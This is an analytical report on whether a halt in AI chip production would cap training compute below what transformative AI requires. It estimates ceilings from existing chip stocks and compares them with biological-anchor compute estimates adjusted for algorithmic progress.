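# Would a halt in chip supply keep AI below the compute needed for transformative AI?

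## The question and the quantities it compares

If AI chip supply halted, the plants that make leading AI chips would stop production, but the chips they had already sold would keep running in data centres. A small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), so war, a blockade or a natural disaster could cause a halt. Governments could also choose to halt production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sketched a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in AI chip production that rival states could each verify for themselves.

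Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of chips, so a fixed number of chips limits the largest model anyone can train. If transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) needs more computing than that limit allows, a halt in chip supply would seem to keep it out of reach. Barnett and colleagues thought such a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades even if nobody governed the existing chips or restricted research into better methods, though they added that much depends on how soon it starts. A year later Barnett considered a legal limit on the size of training runs, which can be set far below what the chips could do, and expected governments to need at least some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Under both policies, better methods can keep reducing the computing that a given capability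 needs, and a good part of the difference between decades and months depends on how fast that happens.

### Computing, chips and software

A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine does each second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10^18 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

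Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases this unit on the specified speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 1,979 teraFLOP per second at 8-bit precision, or about 2×10^15 FLOP/s. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database. These figures are peak speeds, and a real training run achieves only a share of the peak, called the utilisation.

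Now take a developer with one million H100e, somewhat more than the 700,000 or so that Epoch AI counts at the largest known AI data centre. The developer trains one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilisation:

10^6 chips × 2×10^15 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 8.64×10^6 seconds ≈ 5×10^27 FLOP

That is ten times the figure for Grok 4. If these were all the chips in the world and no more were coming, 5×10^27 FLOP would be the frozen compute ceiling, meaning the largest training run that a fixed chip stock could support. Training for 200 days would double it, so the ceiling depends on how long a developer is willing to train as well as on the number of chips. The real chip stock, meaning all usable AI chips, is many times larger than a million H100e, and this example only illustrates the arithmetic.

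Software progress, which many papers call algorithmic progress, is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. At a rate of 3× a year, the same model would take about 1,000 in 2024. That rate is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which range from 3× to 60× a year.

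*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to view software progress, as a fall in the compute needed for a given capability or as a rise in the capability that a given amount of compute produces. Effective compute quantifies the second. It is training compute multiplied by software efficiency relative to a base year. With 2026 as the base year and software efficiency tripling each year, a training run of 5×10^27 FLOP in 2028 has an effective compute of 4.5×10^28 FLOP. The resulting model is as capable as one trained with nine times as much compute using 2026 software.

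### Transformative AI and its neighbours

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by its effect, as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave three more concrete ways to qualify:

- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
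- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

The bar for transformative AI is high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition imagine something much smaller, like a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than those that followed the Black Death or the two world wars.

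Defining transformative AI by its effect makes it hard to estimate the FLOP required, because the effect depends on how people use the AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change on that scale. A compute estimate needs a specific ability as its target, and the usual choice is the automation of science. Karnofsky's later *Forecasting transformative AI* uses AI that can do essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance, and describes an attempt to estimate the cost of training it by comparison with the human brain (a "biological anchor"). Ajeya Cotra, who made that estimate, spoke on the podcast AXRP (2021) of a program "or set of software programs" with the required impact. The plural matters because a fixed compute ceiling limits the size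 of one training run, but not what several smaller models could do together.

Human-level AI is a system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that humans can. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the less restrictive term, since an AI could transform the world through a few kinds of work, such as reading the scientific literature and designing experiments, while remaining poor at much else. Conversely, a human-level system might change little if it cost far more to run than a person's salary, and after a halt the existing chips would have to run the AI as well as train it.

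The automation of AI research is narrower still. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "Automated Coder" as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They state its requirement in effective compute. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found significant disagreement about whether automated research would go on to transform the economy. Automated research also matters under a halt because it could speed up the software progress that erodes the ceiling's effect.

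A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government believes serious harm becomes possible. Barnett and colleagues give the example of autonomous replication, paired with a response such as halting development. Several AI companies have written their own thresholds. An AI system could cross such a threshold without causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Barnett would also restrain weaker systems that can accelerate AI development, because they may produce dangerous successors.

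A single compute ceiling can lie above one milestone and below another. For example, if a dangerous hacking ability took 10^26 FLOP with 2026 methods, automated AI research 10^28 and transformative AI 5×10^29, a ceiling of 5×10^27 would not prevent the hacking ability. It would fall short of automated research by only a factor of two.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Current models are very capable but uneven. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Yet Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI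 gave Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for an employee. Training such models can take surprisingly little compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to an Anthropic disclosure that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there cautioned that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, the million H100e in the example could support a run of fifty times 10^26 FLOP, so a halt today would leave developers plenty of room to scale up training.

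Forecasters have mostly placed human-level AI much later. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* survey asked when such AI would be commercially available. To qualify, an AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median year for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting world events, was 2047.

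These dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated it, superforecasters by more. In an earlier wave of the same panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, benchmark results had already exceeded most members' near-term forecasts. The long-range dates could still be right, because AI can improve quickly on benchmarks while progressing slowly on whole jobs.

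At the other extreme, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its largest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. The two sets of forecasts place broadly similar abilities about twenty years apart.

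Neither set is a forecast of a world in which chip production has stopped. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and a halt would end that growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a milder case, in which disappointing returns lead companies to cut investment, and predicts that gains in capability would then depend more on better algorithms.

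### A shortfall, a delay and a cap

Call the compute requirement R(t): the training compute needed to reach a stated capability with the methods available t years after the halt. Call the largest feasible run on the frozen chip stock C(t). The ceiling falls short at time t if

R(t) > C(t)

If run length and utilisation stay constant, C(t) cannot rise after the halt, and it falls as chips fail without being replaced. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though Epoch AI says the exact figures are controversial. R(t) falls as long as researchers keep finding better methods. The inequality can therefore hold on the day of the halt and fail some years later, at the crossing date.

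Go back to the invented requirement of 5×10^29 FLOP and the ceiling of 5×10^27. On the first day the chips fall short by a factor of 100, which sounds safe. If the requirement falls 3× a year, the gap closes in 4.2 years. At 60× a year it closes in a little over one. Wear helps, but not by much: if a fifth of the chips failed every year, the slower case would stretch from 4.2 years to 5.3. In general, for constant rates,

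t = log(R(0) / C(0)) / log(g × s)

where g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year and s is the share of the chips that survives each year. The two lines never meet if g × s is 1 or less.

That last case is a cap, in which nobody ever reaches the capability on the frozen stock. In a delay, somebody does reach it, but later than they would have with new chips. The length of the delay matters more than the label, and it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Bogaart and colleagues find that additions to computing capacity grow 2.5× a year. If the largest feasible run had kept growing at that rate, the gap in the example would have closed in 2.3 years instead of 4.2, so the halt causes a delay of 1.9 years. With the requirement falling 60× a year, the delay is about eleven weeks.

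A hundredfold shortfall at the start of a halt would keep AI below the compute needed for transformative AI only if software progress slowed drastically or ran out before making up the factor of 100. This could happen if progress in algorithms depends on growing hardware, because a halt would stop the growth in computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* adopts the idea of such a dependence only tentatively. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

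Anyone judging a claim that a halt would hold AI below some capability has five things to estimate, in this order:

1. The ceiling: how many usable chips exist, how many of them one developer could gather for a single run, for how long, and at what utilisation.
2. The requirement: how much training compute the capability would take with the methods of the day. Nobody has yet trained a transformative AI, so any figure for it is an extrapolation from brains or from existing models.
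3. The rate at which the requirement falls once the chip stock stops growing. Past rates come from years in which researchers had more chips to experiment with every year.
4. The crossing date, which follows from the first three, and the length of the delay compared with a world where chips kept coming.
5. The lower thresholds: whether automated AI research or a dangerous capability already lies within reach of the frozen stock. If automated research does, the third estimate needs doing again, because the rate may no longer depend on human researchers.

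## Estimating the largest training run the existing chips could support

The frozen compute ceiling is the product of four quantities:

C = N × p × u × T

N is the number of chips in the run, p the peak speed of each chip, u the utilisation and T the length of the run in seconds. At 40% utilisation instead of 30%, the million H100e of the earlier example would do 7×10^27 FLOP in 100 days instead of 5×10^27. Both percentages are assumptions. The results that follow use 40%, and would be a quarter lower at 30%. One H100e does about 7×10^21 FLOP in 100 days at 40%, so the main thing left to estimate is the number of chips, which depends heavily on who is doing the training.

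### One site, one developer, the whole world

The largest AI data centre is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's newest count puts it at 1,475,000 H100e, about twice the 700,000 in Epoch AI's older summary. A 100-day training run on the whole site would use 1.0×10^28 FLOP. Researchers estimate the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of the estimates of a site's power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the chip counts are about as accurate, the run would use between 7×10^27 and 1.4×10^28 FLOP.

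Most large developers have chips at several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet was 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A fleet of 1.74 million would support a run of 1.2×10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI started from the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity that OpenAI disclosed and converted it into chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million. Google DeepMind may have had more, since its range is 1.0 to 2.5 million.

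One site in late 2026 nearly matches the largest fleet of late 2025 mainly because the two counts are a year apart. In December 2025 the largest site held about 470,000 H100e, little more than a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests similar growth in 2026, based on outside forecasts of power capacity. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e by now, enough for 4.8×10^28 FLOP.

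The same newsletter put worldwide sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Treated as one machine, those chips could do 1.4×10^29 FLOP in 100 days. If the stock tripled again in 2026, as it did in 2025, it would reach 60 million H100e, or 4.1×10^29 FLOP. More recent data suggest a slightly lower total. Because the stock tripled in 2025, about 13 million of the 20 million must have been added that year. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5× a year for new capacity, 2026 would add about 33 million, for a total of 53 million and a ceiling of 3.7×10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, which gives almost the same total.

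Another check agrees less well with the sales-based estimate. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the sites Epoch AI tracked in July held about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide. That implies a worldwide total of 44 million H100e, a third more than the sales-based estimate for the middle of the year. The 12 million may include capacity still under construction, which would make the 44 million too high.

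| Who trains | Chips (H100e) | Run of 100 days at 40% (FLOP) | Rough range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site, late 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.0×10^28 | 0.7–1.4×10^28 |
| OpenAI's fleet, December 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.2×10^28 | 0.9–1.5×10^28 |
| OpenAI's fleet, December 2026, if it quadrupled | 7 million | 4.8×10^28 | 3.5–6.0×10^28 |
| All chips sold by December 2025 | 20 million | 1.4×10^29 | 0.9–2.1×10^29 |
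| All chips sold by December 2026, extrapolated | 53 million | 3.7×10^29 | 2.4–5.5×10^29 |

The ranges for the world stock apply a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which Epoch AI gives as the typical uncertainty in its chip estimates. Neither these ranges nor the range for OpenAI in 2026 includes errors in the extrapolation. Estimates for individual chip types can change substantially. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. Since each Trainium2 is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, the correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total.

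### How much of this developers already use

Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is a twentieth of what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days and about 1/700 of the world figure. Some newer models have probably used more, but their developers publish little. When developers disclose neither the hardware nor the model's size, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

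Informal estimates for the largest models of 2026 are based on hardware instead, and are near 10^27 FLOP. For instance, 200,000 H100e running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform 1.3×10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could still support a run eight times as large, and the world's stock of chips could support one nearly 300 times as large.

At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training runs would grow by a factor of eight in about 16 months and by a factor of 300 in three and a half years. They could therefore keep growing after a halt in December 2026, up to the size they were on course to reach around 2028 if each developer kept to one site, or around 2030 if somebody could combine all the chips.

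### What keeps one run from using every chip

The first obstacle to using all the existing chips in one training run is that they belong to different companies. Google, the largest owner, had about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or some 5 million H100e. That could support a run of 3.5×10^28 FLOP, three times what OpenAI's fleet could support, although Google assigns about half of its capacity to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies like these, so an owner that wanted to train a very large model itself could take chips back from its customers if its contracts allowed.

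A government could pool more chips than any company could. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those shares of 53 million H100e are 38 million and 5 million, enough for runs of 2.6×10^29 and 3.7×10^28 FLOP. The Chinese figure is especially uncertain because some of the chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

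Pooled chips need fast links to work as one machine, because during training they repeatedly exchange the results of their calculations and sit idle when the links are too slow. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre and cautions that they "may or may not be networked together". Even the figure of 1.0×10^28 for Colossus 2 therefore assumes good links between its buildings. It also assumes a single user, but SpaceXAI currently shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

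Training across distant sites is possible in principle, and Epoch AI lists it among the ways developers could keep scaling up. Slow links between sites would lower u in the formula. If joining two equal sites halved the utilisation at both, the second site would add nothing. Combining different types of chip causes a similar problem, because code written for one type usually needs rewriting for another. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips.

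A developer could get around slow links by moving chips to one site. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of power for computing hardware in 2028, compared with 1,246 at Colossus 2. If it were filled with existing chips at the same density as Colossus 2, it would hold about 2.7 million H100e and support a run of nearly 2×10^28 FLOP. The largest run possible at a single site could therefore almost double after a halt, without new chips. Gathering the whole stock would require a far larger site, since AI data centres worldwide already had tens of gigawatts of capacity in late 2025.

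A company that used all its chips to train one model would have to shut down its products and stop testing new methods until the run ended. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing to serve its products, which have around a billion users, and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A halt would probably make shutting down products harder, because demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

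It is best to multiply N by the share of chips given to one run. If OpenAI had used a quarter of its December 2025 fleet, the run would have reached 3×10^27 FLOP instead of the 1.2×10^28 possible with the whole fleet. A share near 100% is plausible only for a government programme or a company that expects the finished model to be worth more than several months of revenue.

Run length is the other parameter, and it has an economic limit. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting L years earlier provides more computing, in proportion to L, but commits the developer to hardware and methods that will be L years old at the end. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

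L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. With software improving 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. This matches the median in Epoch AI's analysis, whose 90% range is 6 to 14 months.

A halt makes longer training runs worthwhile, because there is no longer any reason to wait for better hardware. If software efficiency triples each year (g = ln 3), the best run length rises to 11 months, which would more than triple every figure in the table. If it instead improves 60× a year, no run longer than about three months is worth starting. The 100 days used here fall between these cases and are on the short side if software improves slowly.

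All these figures also assume 8-bit arithmetic, the number format on which the H100e is based. Chips run about half as fast with more precise 16-bit numbers, so a developer who needed them for the whole run could reach only about half the ceiling. Using 4-bit numbers could raise the ceiling on chips built for that format, but Epoch AI thinks there is little left to gain from going below the 4 to 8 bits now in common use.

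If chip supply halts at the end of 2026, 10^28 FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the largest training run a developer could do at one site. To reach about 5×10^28 FLOP, the largest developer would have to commit all its chips and link its sites well. All the world's chips together could supply at most about 4×10^29 FLOP in 100 days, and only an extraordinary joint effort could approach that.

### What happens to the stock after production stops

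The working stock would keep growing for some months after a halt, because some of the chips already sold are still in warehouses or waiting for a building to be finished. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running at that date. If it takes two, only 12 million were. At the same proportions, 42 million or 32 million of the 53 million sold by the end of 2026 would be running, and installing the rest would raise the working stock by a quarter or by two-thirds, respectively. This could happen quickly. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks.

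Factories also hold unfinished chips, because production uses silicon wafers and memory well before the finished chip ships. Epoch AI allows for these lags when it estimates demand for components. On the growth path used above, the industry would ship about 11 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026. Each further quarter of output at that level would add a fifth to the stock.

How many of the unfinished chips reach a data centre depends on the cause of the halt. TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips and also joins the memory to the processor, does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. A war there would probably strand most of the unfinished chips, while a negotiated moratorium might let the factories complete them.

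In a long cutoff, the stock of chips would shrink as they broke. The best lifetime figures measure how long chips are used to train frontier models, rather than how long they work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. Developers stopped using those chips for frontier training because better ones replaced them, and many stayed in service for other work. After a halt, no better chips would arrive, so developers would have a strong reason to keep training on old chips for as long as they worked.

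Assumed failure rates can still bound the effect of breakage. If 10% of the chips failed each year, 59% would remain after five years, and the world figure would fall from 3.7×10^29 to 2.2×10^29 FLOP. At 20% a year, about a third would remain, and the figure would fall to 1.2×10^29 FLOP.

However, chips may not fail at a steady rate, because most of the stock is new. On the same growth path, chips sold in 2026 make up 63% of it and chips sold in 2025 another 25%. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 88% of the stock would still work at the end of 2029, 63% at the end of 2030, and none at the end of 2031. Real failures would be more gradual, and operators could slow them by salvaging parts. For a halt of a year or two, failures matter less than the error in the chip counts. Over five years or more, they could make the largest possible training run several times smaller.

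### Where such estimates go wrong

A chip's utilisation rate depends on which peak speed it is measured against. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a run that reaches 40% of that peak performs 4×10^14 operations per second. The same speed is only 20% of the chip's 8-bit peak. Applying the 40% from a report on 16-bit training to an H100e count, which uses 8-bit speed, therefore gives twice the true compute. Multiplying an H100e count by 16-bit speed for a run that will use 8-bit arithmetic gives half the true compute.

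For a training run that starts on the day of the halt, the right count is the number of chips running. Using the number sold instead overstates the largest possible run by 25% to 67%. The number sold is more accurate for a run that starts a year later. Some estimates could also count chips awaiting installation twice, by adding an allowance for them to the number sold.

Treating the world's stock of chips as one machine causes the largest error. The world figure is about 36 times the figure for Colossus 2, which corresponds to 3.3 years of progress if software improves 3× a year. Two analysts who agree on every chip count could therefore disagree by more than three years about when a capability comes within reach, because one assumes a training run at a single site and the other assumes a run using all the world's chips.

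## Estimating the requirement from biological anchors

We can compare the ceilings of 10^28 FLOP for one site and 4×10^29 FLOP for the whole world with estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model. The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated this requirement, assuming the methods of 2020, from how much computing a brain does, how long a person takes to grow up, how much information the genome holds, and how much computing evolution went through to produce humans. Her six estimates range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, a factor of 10^13.

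### From a brain to a training run

The method starts by estimating how much computation the brain does per second. Joseph Carlsmith, in a companion study for Open Philanthropy, counted the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between neurons. The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If each signal is equivalent to 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain runs at about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. Cotra also used 10^15 FLOP/s, half the peak speed of a single H100, as her central value.

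She then assumed that a transformative model would be somewhat less efficient than a brain and need ten times as much compute, 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much as a person takes in during one second. For text, that is three or four words.

Cotra estimated the model's parameter count from its speed. In ordinary neural networks, each parameter (a number set during training) accounts for about 1 to 100 FLOP each time the model processes an input. Cotra expected that running the model 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second would be enough, which gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, so a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s has about 3×10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

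Larger models need more training data, and Cotra estimated that the number of data points grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Her less familiar idea is that data points differ in length. The effective horizon length is roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second. A model that has to learn how to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone could tell. The full formula is

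training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H the horizon length in subjective seconds and P the number of parameters. Cotra's central values for the two constants are K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

Take a horizon of 8.8 hours, or 3.2×10^4 seconds, the middle of her medium range:

- P^0.8 = (3×10^14)^0.8 ≈ 3.8×10^11
- Data points: 1,700 × 3.8×10^11 ≈ 6.5×10^14, about two per parameter
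- Experience: 6.5×10^14 × 3.2×10^4 ≈ 2×10^19 subjective seconds, or some 650 billion years
- Training compute: 2×10^19 × 10^16 = 2×10^35 FLOP

Cotra's own median for this anchor is 3×10^34, about a seventh of that. She drew each input from a wide probability distribution instead of multiplying central values, which can give a different result.

Training compute rises in direct proportion to horizon length, which was her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her toy models, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills that play out over a second, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next longer timescale, and so on up to about 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

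Cotra expected long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and evolution had selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years. But she listed several ways training might avoid long horizons. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as parents do with homework. Researchers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones.

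### The six anchors

The three neural-network anchors (short, medium and long horizon) and the genome anchor use the formula above. The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate total training compute directly.

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds (32 years) it takes a person to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, mainly because AI models need far more data than children do. She then ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already tried without producing transformative AI, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

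The genome anchor keeps the model's speed at 10^16 FLOP/s and the same scaling of data with parameters. But it gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5×10^8, and trains it over horizons of a year or more. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a compact model. She reasoned that if it were possible, training a model to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost only about $2 million, yet nobody had done it.

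For the evolution anchor, Ajeya Cotra added up the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that the average animal did about as much computation as a nematode, 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Main assumptions behind the spread | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
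| Human lifetime | 10^28 | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, skewed upwards | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | Horizon from 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | Horizon from 1 to 32 years; parameters uncertain by 3 orders of magnitude either way | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | Horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | Horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
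| Evolution | 10^41 | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, skewed downwards | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none | none | 10% |

The neural-network anchors are wider than they would be if only their horizons were uncertain, because the model's speed and size are uncertain too. Cotra gives 8.8 hours as the start of the long-horizon range, but only a start of 12 days is consistent with her median of one year and her statement that the three ranges are equally wide.

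Secondary accounts often give different numbers. For instance, a 2022 guide by Epoch AI lists medians of 10^32 and 10^37 for the short and long horizons, with weights of 15% and 20%.

Adding the weights from the smallest anchor to the largest gives 35% by the genome anchor and 65% by the medium-horizon anchor, so the midpoint of the distribution lies in the medium-horizon anchor. A weighted average of the six medians on a logarithmic scale gives 3.5×10^34. The medium-horizon median of 3×10^34 is therefore a fair single figure for Cotra's view in 2020.

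### Converting 2020 FLOP to the methods of 2026

The 3×10^34 FLOP estimate assumes the methods of 2020, so it needs adjusting for software progress before it is compared with a ceiling for late 2026. If software progress has cut the requirement by a factor of 3 each year, six years divide it by 3^6 = 729, which leaves 4.1×10^31 FLOP. Starting from 10^34 instead gives 1.4×10^31. The two starting points differ by a factor of 3, which is only one year of progress at that rate.

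Cotra assumed much slower progress. Epoch AI summarises her forecast as efficiency doubling every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. Over six years, that pace would cut the requirement by a factor of 4 to 8, from 3×10^34 to between 4×10^33 and 8×10^33, which is a small change on a scale of 13 orders of magnitude.

The conversion assumes that software progress multiplies compute by the same factor for every capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* introduces effective compute in the same way. With software progress of 3× a year, the anchors compare with the two ceilings as follows.

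| Anchor | Requirement in late 2026 (FLOP) | One site (10^28) | All chips in the world (4×10^29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 1.4×10^25 | Enough 730 times over | Enough 29,000 times over |
| Short horizon | 1.4×10^28 | Too small by a factor of 1.4 | Enough 29 times over |
| Genome | 4.1×10^30 | Too small by a factor of 410 | Too small by a factor of 10 |
| Medium horizon | 4.1×10^31 | Too small by a factor of 4,100 | Too small by a factor of 100 |
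| Long horizon | 1.4×10^35 | Too small by a factor of 14 million | Too small by a factor of 340,000 |
| Evolution | 1.4×10^38 | Too small by a factor of 14 billion | Too small by a factor of 340 million |

The lifetime anchor can mostly be discarded. Grok 4 was trained with 5×10^26 FLOP using 2025 methods, equivalent to about 1.2×10^29 FLOP using 2020 methods. That is twelve times the lifetime anchor's median, and no new industrial revolution has followed. Cotra made a similar correction in 2020, when she assigned zero probability to transformative AI requiring less compute than AlphaStar, a 2019 model that played StarCraft. Repeating this correction now would rule out much of the lifetime anchor's range and the low end of the short-horizon anchor's.

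If the short-horizon anchor is right, a halt would come too late to keep AI below the compute needed for transformative AI. Colossus 2 could complete the median training run in about 140 days instead of 100, assuming its buildings work as one machine.

Under the medium-horizon anchor, the world's AI chips fall short by a factor of 100. The gap in the earlier invented example was the same size, and it closed in 4.2 years at 3× a year. Closing it that quickly would require someone to pool every AI chip on Earth. A developer with one site faces a gap 40 times as large.

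The exact figures hardly matter for the last two anchors. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects criticisms of the 10^41 estimate and proposes an alternative based on thermodynamics. Even if the estimate were cut by a factor of a million, the evolution anchor would still require 340 times as much compute as all the world's chips could provide.

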